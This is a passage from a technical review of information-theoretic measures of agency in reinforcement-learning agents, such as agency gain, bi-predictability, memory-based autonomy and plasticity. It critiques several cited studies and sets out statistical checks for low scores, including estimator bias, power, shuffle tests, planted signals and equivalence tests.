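Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measures the same kind of influence through prediction errors. A small recurrent network observes four fluctuating signals and produces an action, and the environment adds twice the action's value to one signal. Two predictors then forecast the next observation from the network's internal state, but only one of them also receives the action. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

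$$\text{agency gain}=\text{Err}_{\text{without action}}-\text{Err}_{\text{with action}}$$

In the two-step example, the outcome after the start state is coded as 0 if the run ends and 1 if it continues to the second state. Under the coin-flipping policy, the best predictor without the action forecasts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. A predictor given the action makes no error, so the gain is 0.25. In the twin, both predictors have a squared error of 0.25, so the gain is 0. If the policy always chooses B in the original example, both predictors are always right and the gain is 0.

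Ye presents agency gain, the prediction error without the action minus the error with it, as an approximation to conditional mutual information. For a single signal with Gaussian errors, however, that information is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two errors. Agency gain therefore depends on the signal's units, unlike the information. Dividing the gain by the error without the action gives the prediction gap, which has no units. For one Gaussian signal, a gap of 84% corresponds to about 1.3 bits.

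Ye also calculates a "spike". This is the factor by which the first predictor's error grows when it receives a zero in place of the real action. Ye compared three ways of choosing actions, with five training runs for each:

| How the policy chose its actions | Prediction gap | Spike | Correlation between successive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried four candidates and took the one on which the predictors disagreed most | 84.1% | 16.6× | 0.78 |
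| Gradient training to maximise agency gain | −4.9% | 16.3× | 0.995 |
| Gradient training to maximise disagreement | 0.4% | 141.5× | 1.00 |

Training the policy to maximise agency gain made it choose nearly the same action at every step, and the gain disappeared (it was −4.9% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero). A constant action shifts the signal by a constant amount, which a predictor that isn't given the action learns as part of the signal. Knowing the action then doesn't improve the prediction, although the action still affects the signal at every step.

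The spike of about 140 came from the policy trained to maximise disagreement, which locked in the same way. The predictor that received the action had learned to rely on one fixed value, so giving it a zero produced a large error. Ye concludes that the spike is not diagnostic for locked policies. These results replace earlier ones affected by coding errors, including one that kept the training signal from reaching the policy.

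The spike can also be too low. During an early phase with random actions, the prediction gap was 98.8% but the spike was only 0.95. The predictor had learned what actions do, but the untrained policy in Ye's spike test chose actions close to zero, so replacing them with zeros changed little. On a chaotic signal, the first method in the table gave a spike of 142 in a single run, which Ye attributes to the signal's small amplitude. A large spike can come from a varied policy, a constant action or a low-amplitude signal.

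The locked-action result comes from five runs of a small network, but the derivation above explains why it should hold more widely. Agency gain depends on variation in the actions, so a low gain is informative only alongside a measure of that variation. If the actions hardly vary, someone has to make the system try others before the gain can be evidence about control.

### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, measure how tightly states, actions and outcomes constrain one another. Bi-predictability is the information that the state and action give about the next state, as a fraction of the three entropies added together:

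$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

The numerator can't exceed H(S′), nor can it exceed H(S) + H(A), so P is at most 1/2. The numerator also splits into two parts:

$$I(S,A;S')=I(S;S')+I(A;S'\mid S)$$

Only the second part involves the action's influence, so a high P doesn't imply control. For example, if an environment alternates between two states whatever the learner does, a policy that chooses actions by coin flip still has a P of 1/3, because the present state alone predicts the next one.

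Hafez and colleagues add a predictive asymmetry, which is the uncertainty about outcomes given causes minus the uncertainty about causes given outcomes:

$$\Delta H=H(S'\mid S,A)-H(S,A\mid S')$$

Under one proposed definition, a system has agency if the state does not fully determine its actions (H(A|S) > 0), its actions affect the next state (I(A;S′|S) > 0), and ΔH is not zero. The first condition excludes every deterministic policy by definition, including the optimal policy in the two-step example.

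The asymmetry adds less than it seems to. Expanding the formula gives ΔH = H(S′) − H(S) − H(A|S). In a long, steady record, present and next states have the same distribution, so H(S′) and H(S) cancel, leaving −H(A|S), which measures the randomness of the policy a second time. Hafez and colleagues simulated 600 runs of a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and treat its ΔH of almost exactly zero as a confirmed prediction. But any steady process without actions, including pure noise, would give the same result.

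Hafez and colleagues' main test with learned policies used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with 17 state variables and 6 motors. They trained 11 policies with the SAC algorithm and 10 with PPO, each from a different random seed, and then froze them. Under normal conditions, P was 0.33 and ΔH was −0.56. They say that trained agents "converge" to this P, but they give no value for untrained policies.

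The way they prepared the data could also push P towards 1/3. They divided each variable into three bins, which allows about 129 million combinations for 17 variables, but estimated the entropies from windows of only 300 steps. If no combination of states or of actions repeated within a window, every entropy and the shared information would equal log₂ 300, and P would be exactly 1/3 whatever the policy did. The non-zero ΔH implies that some states did repeat, so this extreme case doesn't apply, but a comparison with shuffled data would show how much of the 0.33 is due to estimator bias. Coarse bins can also make a deterministic policy appear to choose between actions, because different exact states share a bin.

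Hafez and colleagues then tested whether the measures detect disturbances. Each run had 50 episodes, and at episode 15 they introduced one of eight changes:

- noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on the actions
- noise of 1% or 3% on the observations
- a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso
- a 10% increase in gravity

An alarm went off when a signal moved more than three standard deviations from its pre-disturbance average. The combined alarm, which responded to P, ΔH or either of the two uncertainties in ΔH, detected 89.3% of disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. An alarm based on reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows.

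This comparison favours the combined alarm because any of four signals can trigger it, whereas reward is a single signal. Hafez and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. About 117 non-overlapping windows follow the disturbance, so a signal with normally distributed fluctuations would cross the threshold at least once in about 27% of runs even if nothing had changed. The rate would be higher with four signals. The delays are better evidence, because each of the four signals alone had a median delay of 67 to 75 windows, well below that of reward.

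The number of runs is also unclear. Hafez and colleagues state that they excluded five of the 21 seeds from the detection analysis because returns before the disturbance were too unstable to set a threshold. At eight trials per seed, the remaining 16 seeds would give 128 trials, but they report 168 trials, the total for all 21 seeds, and a significance test on 21 seeds. If they did exclude the unstable runs, the detection rates apply only to policies that were easy to monitor. At best, the experiment supports using P as a warning that the dynamics have changed, not as a measure of agency.

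### Autonomy and reliance on memory

A record that includes the learner's internal memory allows a different kind of measure. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, a journal paper, treat autonomy as independence from immediate control by the environment. Let M be the memory state, M′ the next memory state and E the state of the environment. They use two measures that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008:

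$$A_0=I(M';M\mid E),\qquad A^*=I(M';M)$$

A₀ is meant for a learner that the environment drives but that cannot affect the environment, and A\* for a learner that drives its environment. To see where the information comes from, Ingel and colleagues apply partial information decomposition, which divides what M and E together reveal about M′ into four parts:

- **Unique to memory:** only M provides it.
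- **Unique to the environment:** only E provides it.
- **Shared:** either M or E would provide it alone.
- **Synergy:** it takes both M and E.

Suppose M and E are independent fair coin flips and M′ is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither one alone gives any information about M′, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergy. A₀ is the unique memory information plus synergy, which is 1 bit in this example. A\* is the unique memory information plus the shared part, which is 0. Researchers have not agreed on one formula for the four parts, but Ingel and colleagues obtained qualitatively similar results with two of the proposed formulas.

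Ingel and colleagues' first environment was a 5-by-5 grid where food appears in the corners. The learner gets a reward of 10 for reaching the food and loses 1 for each move, and the food may vanish before the learner arrives. The learner had no memory, so they defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. They tracked the measures as an exact planning algorithm improved the policy.

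Shared information rose as the policy improved, while the autonomy measures fell towards the end of training. When the food vanished with a probability of only 4% per step, the optimal policy always pursued it, so the food's location alone determined where the learner was heading and the unique memory information ended at 0. Ingel and colleagues suggest that optimal behaviour is more restrictive and leaves less room for autonomy.

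In the second environment, a neural network with memory had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. At each step the environment hid the current symbol with a fixed probability. Ingel and colleagues tested 11 hiding probabilities from 0 to 1, with 30 training runs for each. They sorted the memory into 15 bins and estimated the measures from 600 steps at a time, a small sample for a table of 1,350 combinations (15 × 15 × 6).

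When the environment hid most symbols, shared information rose and fell with the learner's success during training. At the end of training, A₀ was a larger share of the total information when the environment hid the pattern more often. Raw A₀ could still fall because the total fell, so the raw and relative scores can show opposite trends.

Ingel and colleagues checked the interpretation by giving the trained networks false symbols with a probability of 20%. Networks with more unique memory information coped better, and the correlation was stronger when the pattern was usually hidden. This is useful evidence that the measure tracks reliance on memory, because the measure predicts behaviour under a change that wasn't used to calculate it. A second test, which replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2, showed no interesting relationship. Most networks copied the new pattern when they could see it and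 produced the old one when they couldn't.

A network can rely on memory without controlling what it remembers. In the second environment, it can have a high A₀ even though the pattern continues in the same way whatever the network does. Autonomy also doesn't require any response to the world. A clock that cycles evenly through three internal states, independently of its surroundings, scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on both A₀ and A\*.

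### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

A measure of how observations affect actions would give the clock a score of zero. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, propose such a measure and call it plasticity. If the learner acts first at each step, its plasticity in one environment over n steps is

$$\mathfrak{P}=\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_1,\dots,O_{i-1};\,A_i\mid A_1,\dots,A_{i-1})$$

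Each term is the information that past observations give about the next action, beyond what past actions give. The general definition also covers any time interval and takes the maximum over a set of environments.

The mathematics treats a learner and its environment alike, since each receives one stream of symbols and produces another. Abel and colleagues prove that a learner's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the learner, and that the learner's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In their poker example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Bob's plasticity equals Alice's empowerment.

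They also prove that a given learner and environment can't have unlimited amounts of both over the same interval. The total information between actions and observations is the sum of the information flowing in each direction, and the length of the interval and the number of possible symbols limit that total. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the mouse can only learn from it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. Lucas and Precup found a similar pattern in a gridworld, where a policy that maximises plasticity takes the agent to a room in which every action leads to a random place.

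In *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, Dubnov (2026) estimates a related flow of information in a simulated four-limbed walker. One predictor forecasts a limb's action from its own context, and another also receives force readings from the other limbs. When a limb and the central control both failed, the readings improved the forecast by 2.28 bits per action, but the standard deviation across the predictor's training runs was 2.32. Dubnov also shuffled the readings across samples to check that their timing mattered. The readings gave no comparable, stable advantage in forecasting the walker's later error, so information can affect an action without a detectable effect on the eventual outcome.

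Plasticity is also forced to 0 for every learner in a deterministic environment, because past actions already determine every observation and the observations therefore add no information. By the mirror result, the same reasoning applies to a deterministic policy. Its observations determine its actions, so the information that flows from its actions to its observations is 0.

Both zeros appear in the two-step example. The table uses a version of this example that returns to the start state whenever a run ends. Values are in bits per step, except for P, which has no unit.

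| Environment and policy | I(A;S′\|S) | P | ΔH | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, B then A | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Example, fair coin | 0.67 | 0.32 | −1 | 0 |
| Twin, B then A | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Twin, fair coin | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | 0 |

P separates the two environments here, but only because the twin's transitions are random. A twin that alternated between its states regardless of the action would score 0.33 with either policy. ΔH depends only on the policy, as the derivation above implies.

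Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Calculated from the record, both are zero for the optimal policy in the two-step example, although it has full control and makes the best use of it. The definitions can avoid these forced zeros by allowing a maximum over other policies for empowerment and over other environments for plasticity. Abel and colleagues cite Philippe Capdepuy's distinction between potential information flow, which takes such a maximum, and actual flow under one policy. However, a record of one deterministic policy in one environment doesn't contain the data needed to calculate the potential quantities.

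## Which statistical checks must a low score pass?

A record can be too small as well as too narrow. Twenty runs may give a low score in an environment where 2,000 would give a high one, and a policy may score low because its training ended too early. More data, runs or training would remove these errors, but not the errors that remain even when the score is calculated exactly.

The first check is whether the policy was trained, because statistical tests on an untrained policy give no evidence about a trained one. The second is the direction of the estimator's bias, since a low score is more convincing from a method that tends to overestimate. The third is whether there were enough runs to reveal an effect. The fourth tests the whole analysis on shuffled data and planted signals. An equivalence test comes last because it can support a claim of absence only if the earlier checks succeed.

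### Has training finished?

An untrained policy chooses more or less at random, so its MEG is close to 0 in any environment. In a small MDP, a researcher can work out exactly how much is left to learn. A planner such as value iteration starts with a guess for every optimal action value and applies the formula for Q\* repeatedly until the values stop changing. The trained policy's return J then goes on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1:

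$$\frac{J(\pi)-J_{\text{random}}}{J^*-J_{\text{random}}}$$

In the two-step example, random choice returns 1.175 and the optimal policy returns 2.7. A policy that returns 2.5 is at 0.87 on this scale. One that always chooses A is at −0.11 and has probably not finished learning. In the no-control twin, the optimal and random returns are equal, so the scale is undefined and training can't change the return.

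Larger environments rarely allow exact planning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends a low and a high reference point: a policy that acts at random and an "oracle" with information or computing power that the learner lacks. Studies of Atari games often put random play at 0 and an average human at 1, but algorithms can score far above 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two that scored above 50 on a single game, so a score of 1 doesn't show that training is complete.

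A learning curve plots return against the amount of training. According to Patterson and colleagues, a curve that is still rising reflects early learning, and one that has been flat for many steps reflects final performance. But a curve can also be flat because the learner is stuck. Suppose a learner in the two-step example starts with all its estimates at 0, tries A first and always repeats the action with the highest estimate. It will never try B, so its curve will be flat at 1 from the first run.

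State coverage measures how many of the reachable states the learner has visited and how often. It reveals this problem because the stuck learner has seen only one of the two states. Patterson and colleagues observed similar failures in larger tasks. Some DQN learners stayed in a corner of a cliff-edge gridworld in every run, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

The time limit on each run can also hide differences between policies. MountainCar gives a reward of −1 per step, and its common version stops after 200 steps, so nearly all of Oller and colleagues' random networks tied at −200. Patterson and colleagues tested one learning algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps and found that short limits hid much of the variation between runs and made the average look better. If the return spread in such a task is low, it should be recalculated with a longer limit.

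Sometimes a score is low because the learner is too small for the task. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple learners to find a hidden goal in a 13-by-13 grid, with a reward of 1 each time they reached it. Learners with 16 adjustable weights per action earned an average total reward of 184, and those with 576 earned 7,784. A low goal-directedness score for one of the small learners might be correct for its policy, but it would not be evidence about what the grid allows. Even PPO, a standard algorithm, found no optimal policy in 60 of the 155 environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

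Poor settings can also lower a score. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN did badly on a lunar-landing task with settings tuned for another environment, and much better after retuning. But tuning can inflate a score, because the best of many noisy averages is partly due to luck. Martin and colleagues avoided this by choosing each learner's step size on one set of 30 runs and reporting results from 30 new ones.

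Reporting the best evaluation during training, instead of the final one, inflates scores in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues found that this practice changed some Atari scores by more than the difference between the algorithms. An agency score should therefore come from a checkpoint chosen in advance.

### Which way is the estimator biased?

An estimator is a method for calculating a score from data, and it is biased if its errors don't average out to zero. The simplest estimator of mutual information, the plug-in estimator, counts how often each combination of action and outcome occurs and puts these frequencies into the formula. It tends to give too high a value, because chance patterns in a small sample look like a relationship. If the actions have no effect, the bias after N independent samples is about

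$$\frac{(|A|-1)(|S|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of possible next states.

The formula follows from the bias of entropy. Sampled frequencies are on average more uneven than the true probabilities, so plug-in entropy is too low, by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for K possible outcomes. Mutual information is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the next states, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy has the most possible outcomes, |A| × |S|, so its estimate is the furthest below the true value, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high.

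With 4 actions, 25 next states and 200 samples, the bias is 0.26 bits even when the learner has no control. With 2,000 samples, it is 0.026 bits. Conditional mutual information increases the bias because it takes the present state into account, which divides the samples among states. If there are 25 present states with 5 possible next states each, the 200 samples leave only 8 per state, and the same approximation gives a bias of about 1.1 bits, more than half of the 2 bits that four actions can carry.

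Other estimators err in the other direction:

| Estimate | Usual error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information from counts | Too high | Chance patterns look like influence |
| Number of reachable states seen in a sample | Too low | Rare states have not come up yet |
| Network that guesses the action, tested on new data | Too low | The network is imperfect |
| Contrastive estimate | Too low | The batch size sets a limit |
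| Return spread from single runs | Too high | Luck adds to the variation |
| MEG for a known utility, fitted to few runs | Too high | β adapts to chance choices |
| MEG for an unknown utility | Either | Overfitting raises it and a poor search lowers it |

If the actions varied, a plug-in score near zero is better evidence that they had little influence in the recorded data than a similar score from a neural network.

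A contrastive estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits, where K is the number of candidate outcomes a network is given for each action. One candidate is the action's real outcome and the other K − 1 come from other samples, and the network is trained to pick out the real one. The estimate is log₂ K minus the network's average prediction loss in bits, and that loss can't be negative.

With a batch of 16, the estimate cannot exceed 4 bits. Suppose each action sequence leads with certainty to one of 64 equally likely states, so the true value is 6 bits. Even a perfect network would score only about 3.8 bits, slightly below the limit because the 15 other outcomes sometimes include the same state as the real one. With 1,024 states, the true value is 10 bits, but the estimate rises only to 4.0. A researcher comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the two environments offer almost the same control.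 If the score rises when the researcher repeats the analysis with a larger batch, the batch size was limiting it.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every method of a certain kind. Suppose a method gives a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Then for any N of at least 50 samples, with probability at least 0.96, the bound it gives is no higher than

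$$2\ln N + 5\ \text{nats}$$

The proof relies on outcomes too rare to repeat in a sample of size N. Given a distribution with an enormous number of such outcomes, McAllester and Stratos construct another that has only a fixed multiple of N² outcomes. Samples from the two usually look alike because rare outcomes hardly ever repeat in either. The second distribution's entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method whose lower bound must be valid for every distribution therefore can't report one above that limit, even when the sample comes from the first distribution.

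The limit hardly matters in toy environments. For 200 samples it is 15.6 nats, or 22.5 bits, far more than the 6.64 bits of empowerment available in a 100-cell maze. It matters when observations are images and the true value could be hundreds of bits. A guaranteed bound of 100 bits would require about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes, from a related theorem, that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

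McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular neural estimator, MINE, needs far fewer samples. They instead propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This estimate can be large with a realistic amount of data, but it is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true value.

With continuous data, the researcher also has to choose how to divide each variable into bins. Hafez and colleagues chose three equal-width bins per variable after finding that four gave unreliable estimates and that bins with equal numbers of samples gave flat, uninformative results. Those equal-count bins spread the data more evenly, so fewer combinations of values repeat within a window. That pushes bi-predictability towards 1/3 and could explain the flat results. Choosing the bins whose results look most informative can favour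 the pattern the researcher hopes to find.

### Could the study have detected an effect?

A seed is a number that sets a program's random-number generator. Changing it changes the network's starting weights, the actions the learner tries and the chance events in the environment, so each seed produces a separately trained policy. The sample size for any claim about a training method is therefore the number of seeds, however many steps are recorded from each policy.

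Scores can differ greatly between random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, with identical settings except for the seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages, a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally suggest that the groups had used different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will produce very different averages by chance.

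Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. For a comparison of two groups, the number of runs per group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power, so n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per group, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. The exact calculation for a t-test adds about one run per group in each case.

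*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning results with a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points requires 16 runs per group, 3 points requires 44, and 2 points requires 99. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on such calculations, warns that real error rates can differ from the calculated ones when the data violate the test's assumptions.

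Most studies use far fewer runs, with 3 to 10 typical in deep reinforcement learning, according to Agarwal and colleagues. With five runs per group, a t-test has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. The difference must be about two standard deviations for that chance to reach 80%. Ye compared three ways of choosing actions, using five runs for each. That was enough to distinguish the one with a prediction gap of 84% from the two with gaps near zero, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between those two.

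The calculation is different when each result is a yes or no. Suppose a researcher trains 20 policies and none shows any sign of pursuing a goal. If the true rate of goal pursuit is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.14, so a true rate of up to about 14% is compatible with the result. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same 5% threshold takes 299 policies without a case.

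The same reasoning applies to random policies. In one of Oller and colleagues' MountainCar samples, at most about one network in a thousand scored better than −200. A researcher who drew only 20 such networks would see no spread in their scores about 98% of the time.

Rare failures also make small samples unreliable. Patterson and colleagues describe a navigation task, PuddleWorld, in which about 5% of DQN runs ended very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case both the average and its reliability are overstated. In their example, four kinds of interval calculated from ten runs missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough to show the real variation, and 30 gave an accurate average.

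Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If two learners face the same starting states and the same chance events, subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the luck. With a correlation of 0.75 between paired scores, 16 pairs can detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which would otherwise need 63 runs per group. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random-number generators for the learner and the environment. With a shared generator, a larger network uses more random numbers at the start, so the two learners begin in different states and the pairing is lost.

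### Intervals over seeds

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for an average score. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default method because it makes few assumptions about how scores are distributed. For n trained policies, it works as follows:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Calculate the average of the drawn scores.
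3. Repeat both steps about 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages as the ends of a 95% interval.

The bootstrap can't account for a kind of policy that never appeared in the sample, so its interval missed the true average on the ten PuddleWorld runs. The more cautious Bernstein interval contained the true average, but it was so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

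For sets of tasks, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each task separately. They tested it on 26 Atari games by training one algorithm many times and checking how often the confidence intervals contained the true value. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The ten-run result depends on combining 26 games, for a total of 260 scores. Studies of agency often use a single environment, where ten runs give only ten scores.

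The interquartile mean removes the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for benchmarks with many games, where a few extreme results can dominate the ordinary mean. It also varies less than the median, for which they needed 50 to 100 runs per game.

The interquartile mean can hide a small number of goal-directed policies. Suppose 4 of 20 trained policies have a MEG of 2 bits and the other 16 have 0.02. The ordinary mean is 0.42 bits, but the interquartile mean is 0.02 because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, including all four goal-directed policies. Patterson and colleagues similarly object that the interquartile mean can hide rare failures, and they consider it most useful across collections of environments.

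The mean return may not be close to the return of any actual policy. In 1,000 DQN runs on MountainCar, the mean was about −425, but most policies got about −450 and some got −250. A tolerance interval shows this variation better, because it gives a range that contains, for example, 90% of the policies that a training method produces, with a stated level of confidence. More runs make the interval more accurate but don't shrink its width to zero.

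Overlapping confidence intervals are a poor reason to say that two scores are the same. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is already about 0.006. A confidence interval for the difference is a better guide and shows how large the difference might be.

Testing many differences produces false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result when no effect exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It also makes real effects harder to detect, which is a problem when the question is whether something is absent. With five comparisons, the number of runs per group needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation rises from 16 to 24.

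Martin and colleagues tested whether a visible path or landmark lets a small learner match a larger one that sees neither. For each type of marking, they tested ten relevant pairs of linear learners at the 5% level and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. With landmarks, one of the ten results was significant, with a p-value of about 0.01 when recalculated from the reported averages and standard errors. That would not pass the threshold of 0.005 after correcting for ten tests. With the shortest path visible, learners with 16 weights earned 6,467 on average, compared with 1,921 for learners with 64 weights and no path. This difference would easily pass the corrected threshold.

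### Does the score exceed what shuffled actions give?

Shuffling the actions turns a record into its own null model. For a measure of how much actions influence the next state, the test works as follows:

1. Calculate the score from the real record.
2. Within each state, redistribute the recorded actions at random among the visits to that state.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and find the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

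The shuffled records keep the policy's choice frequencies and the environment's transition frequencies but break the link between each action and its outcome. Their scores have the same estimator bias as the real score. In the earlier case of 4 actions, 25 next states and 200 samples, but with every sample starting from one state, shuffled scores average about 0.26 bits and 95% of them are below about 0.33. A real score of 0.30 bits would therefore not be evidence of control.

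A real score well below the shuffled range, such as 0.10 bits, suggests a fault in the analysis. The analyst may have corrected the real score for bias but not the shuffled ones. The score could also be this low if the environment runs through its outcomes in a fixed order and every action is paired with every outcome equally often.

The shuffle should stay within each state. In the umbrella example, mixing actions from rainy and dry days would break the link between umbrellas and today's weather. The real record would then score higher than the shuffled ones even though umbrellas have no effect on tomorrow's rain.

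When actions change slowly over time, the analyst needs a different shuffle. In the best of Ye's three methods, successive actions had a correlation of 0.78. Two slowly changing signals often match by chance. Shuffling single actions removes the slow change, so the shuffled scores come out too low and the real score looks significant too easily. The analyst can instead swap entire action records between runs or shift the whole sequence by a random number of steps.

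The test needs enough data to be conclusive. Suppose we run the coin-flipping policy four times in the two-step example, and it happens to choose each action twice at the start. The real score is the full 1 bit. There are only six ways to arrange two As and two Bs, and two of them give 1 bit, so the p-value is 1/3. With eight runs and four of each action, the p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

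The test is uninformative for a deterministic policy. Such a policy always takes the same action in a given state, so shuffling actions within states never changes the score.

For Hafez and colleagues' HalfCheetah data, the analyst would shuffle the next states among the state–action pairs and recompute the score. If the average score after shuffling were close to the reported 0.33, the reported score would be mostly estimator bias. If the average were 0.10, most of the reported score would reflect real structure, though not necessarily the influence of actions.

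### Can the analysis recover a planted signal?

Shuffling shows what result an analysis gives when there is no signal to find. To see what it gives when there is a signal, the researcher plants one by building an environment with a known score, then collects the same amount of data as in the real study and runs the entire analysis on it.

The two-step example is convenient for this because the slip rate sets the amount of control. The table shows the true one-step empowerment in the start state and roughly how many coin-flipping runs a standard test at the 5% level needs for 80% power.

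| Slip rate | True score | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 11 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 30 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 195 |
| 50% (same as the twin) | 0 bits | No effect to detect |

An analysis that reliably detects 0.53 bits may still miss 0.03 bits, so the planted signal has to be as small as the smallest effect that matters. Repeating the test many times and counting how often the signal is detected measures the power of the whole analysis directly. This is useful for neural estimators, because the sample-size formula doesn't apply to them.

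Agarwal and colleagues tested ways of summarising Atari results by comparing an algorithm with itself, using different runs, after raising one set of scores by a fixed percentage. With the median, it took 25 runs to detect a 25% increase reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% increase. When they raised neither set, the two could still differ by 20%, even with 100 runs each. Detecting increases took fewer runs with the interquartile mean.

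The planted signal has to enter at the beginning of the analysis. If a researcher adds it after binning the data, it can't reveal that the bins destroy information. If a network learns to estimate the score, it has to learn from the planted data in the same way as from the real data. Testing in an environment with a known correct policy would probably have exposed the coding error that kept Ye's training signal from reaching the policy.

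Patterson and colleagues give similar advice for learning algorithms in general. They suggest starting with a very simple environment where the researcher is highly confident of the outcome, such as a small grid where the learner has to remember pressing a button. They add that surprises are very common at this stage and are easier to explain than in a large environment.

A score can also respond to the wrong feature of a planted signal, as Xu and Rivera's classifiers probably did in the Taxi test. Researchers can check for this by planting several signals of the same strength that differ in irrelevant ways, such as how often the policy stays in place.

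### Is the effect smaller than a stated margin?

A low score may pass every check so far and still not show that the structure is absent. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. Agarwal and colleagues list treating such a result as proof of no effect among the common misreadings of significance tests, and recommend reporting intervals instead.

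Statistically significant results are also weaker evidence than they look. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true effect, not the probability that the finding is false. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, as many as 26% of findings with a p-value of 0.05 were false.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is negligible. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The difference passes at the 5% level if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

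Suppose two training methods produce policies whose MEG differs by 0.02 bits on average. The standard deviation between runs is 0.5 bits, and the researcher has set an equivalence margin of 0.25 bits. With 10 runs per group, the 90% interval is −0.37 to 0.41 bits. The difference isn't significant, but the interval extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With 50 runs per group and the same average difference, the interval is −0.15 to 0.19 bits, and the methods count as equivalent.

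An equivalence test needs slightly more data than an ordinary test for a difference. If the true difference is zero and the margin is half a standard deviation, an equivalence test needs 69 runs per group for 80% power, while an ordinary test needs 63 to detect a difference of that size. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed.

A score that can't be negative, such as mutual information, needs only one side of the test. The researcher corrects the estimate for bias and checks that the upper end of its interval is below the margin. This can show that a policy's actions had very little influence in the recorded data, but not that the score is exactly zero.

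The result depends on the margin, so the margin needs a justification. Even a margin of 0.05 bits can be too wide. Suppose actions in the second state of the two-step example slip 40% of the time. If the two endings count as separate states, empowerment there is 0.03 bits, which is within the margin. But choosing A still earns 1.8 on average and choosing B earns 1.2, a difference of 0.6 units of reward. A researcher who cares about consequences should first decide what difference in return is negligible and then calculate the margin in bits from that.

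## When does the formula itself produce the score?

A researcher with a complete table of an environment's transitions and rewards can calculate a score without sampling error. The score can still mislead, because researchers seldom report the raw quantity. They divide it by a maximum, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, cap it or average it with other scores. Any of these steps can lower the score or change a ranking while the environment stays the same.

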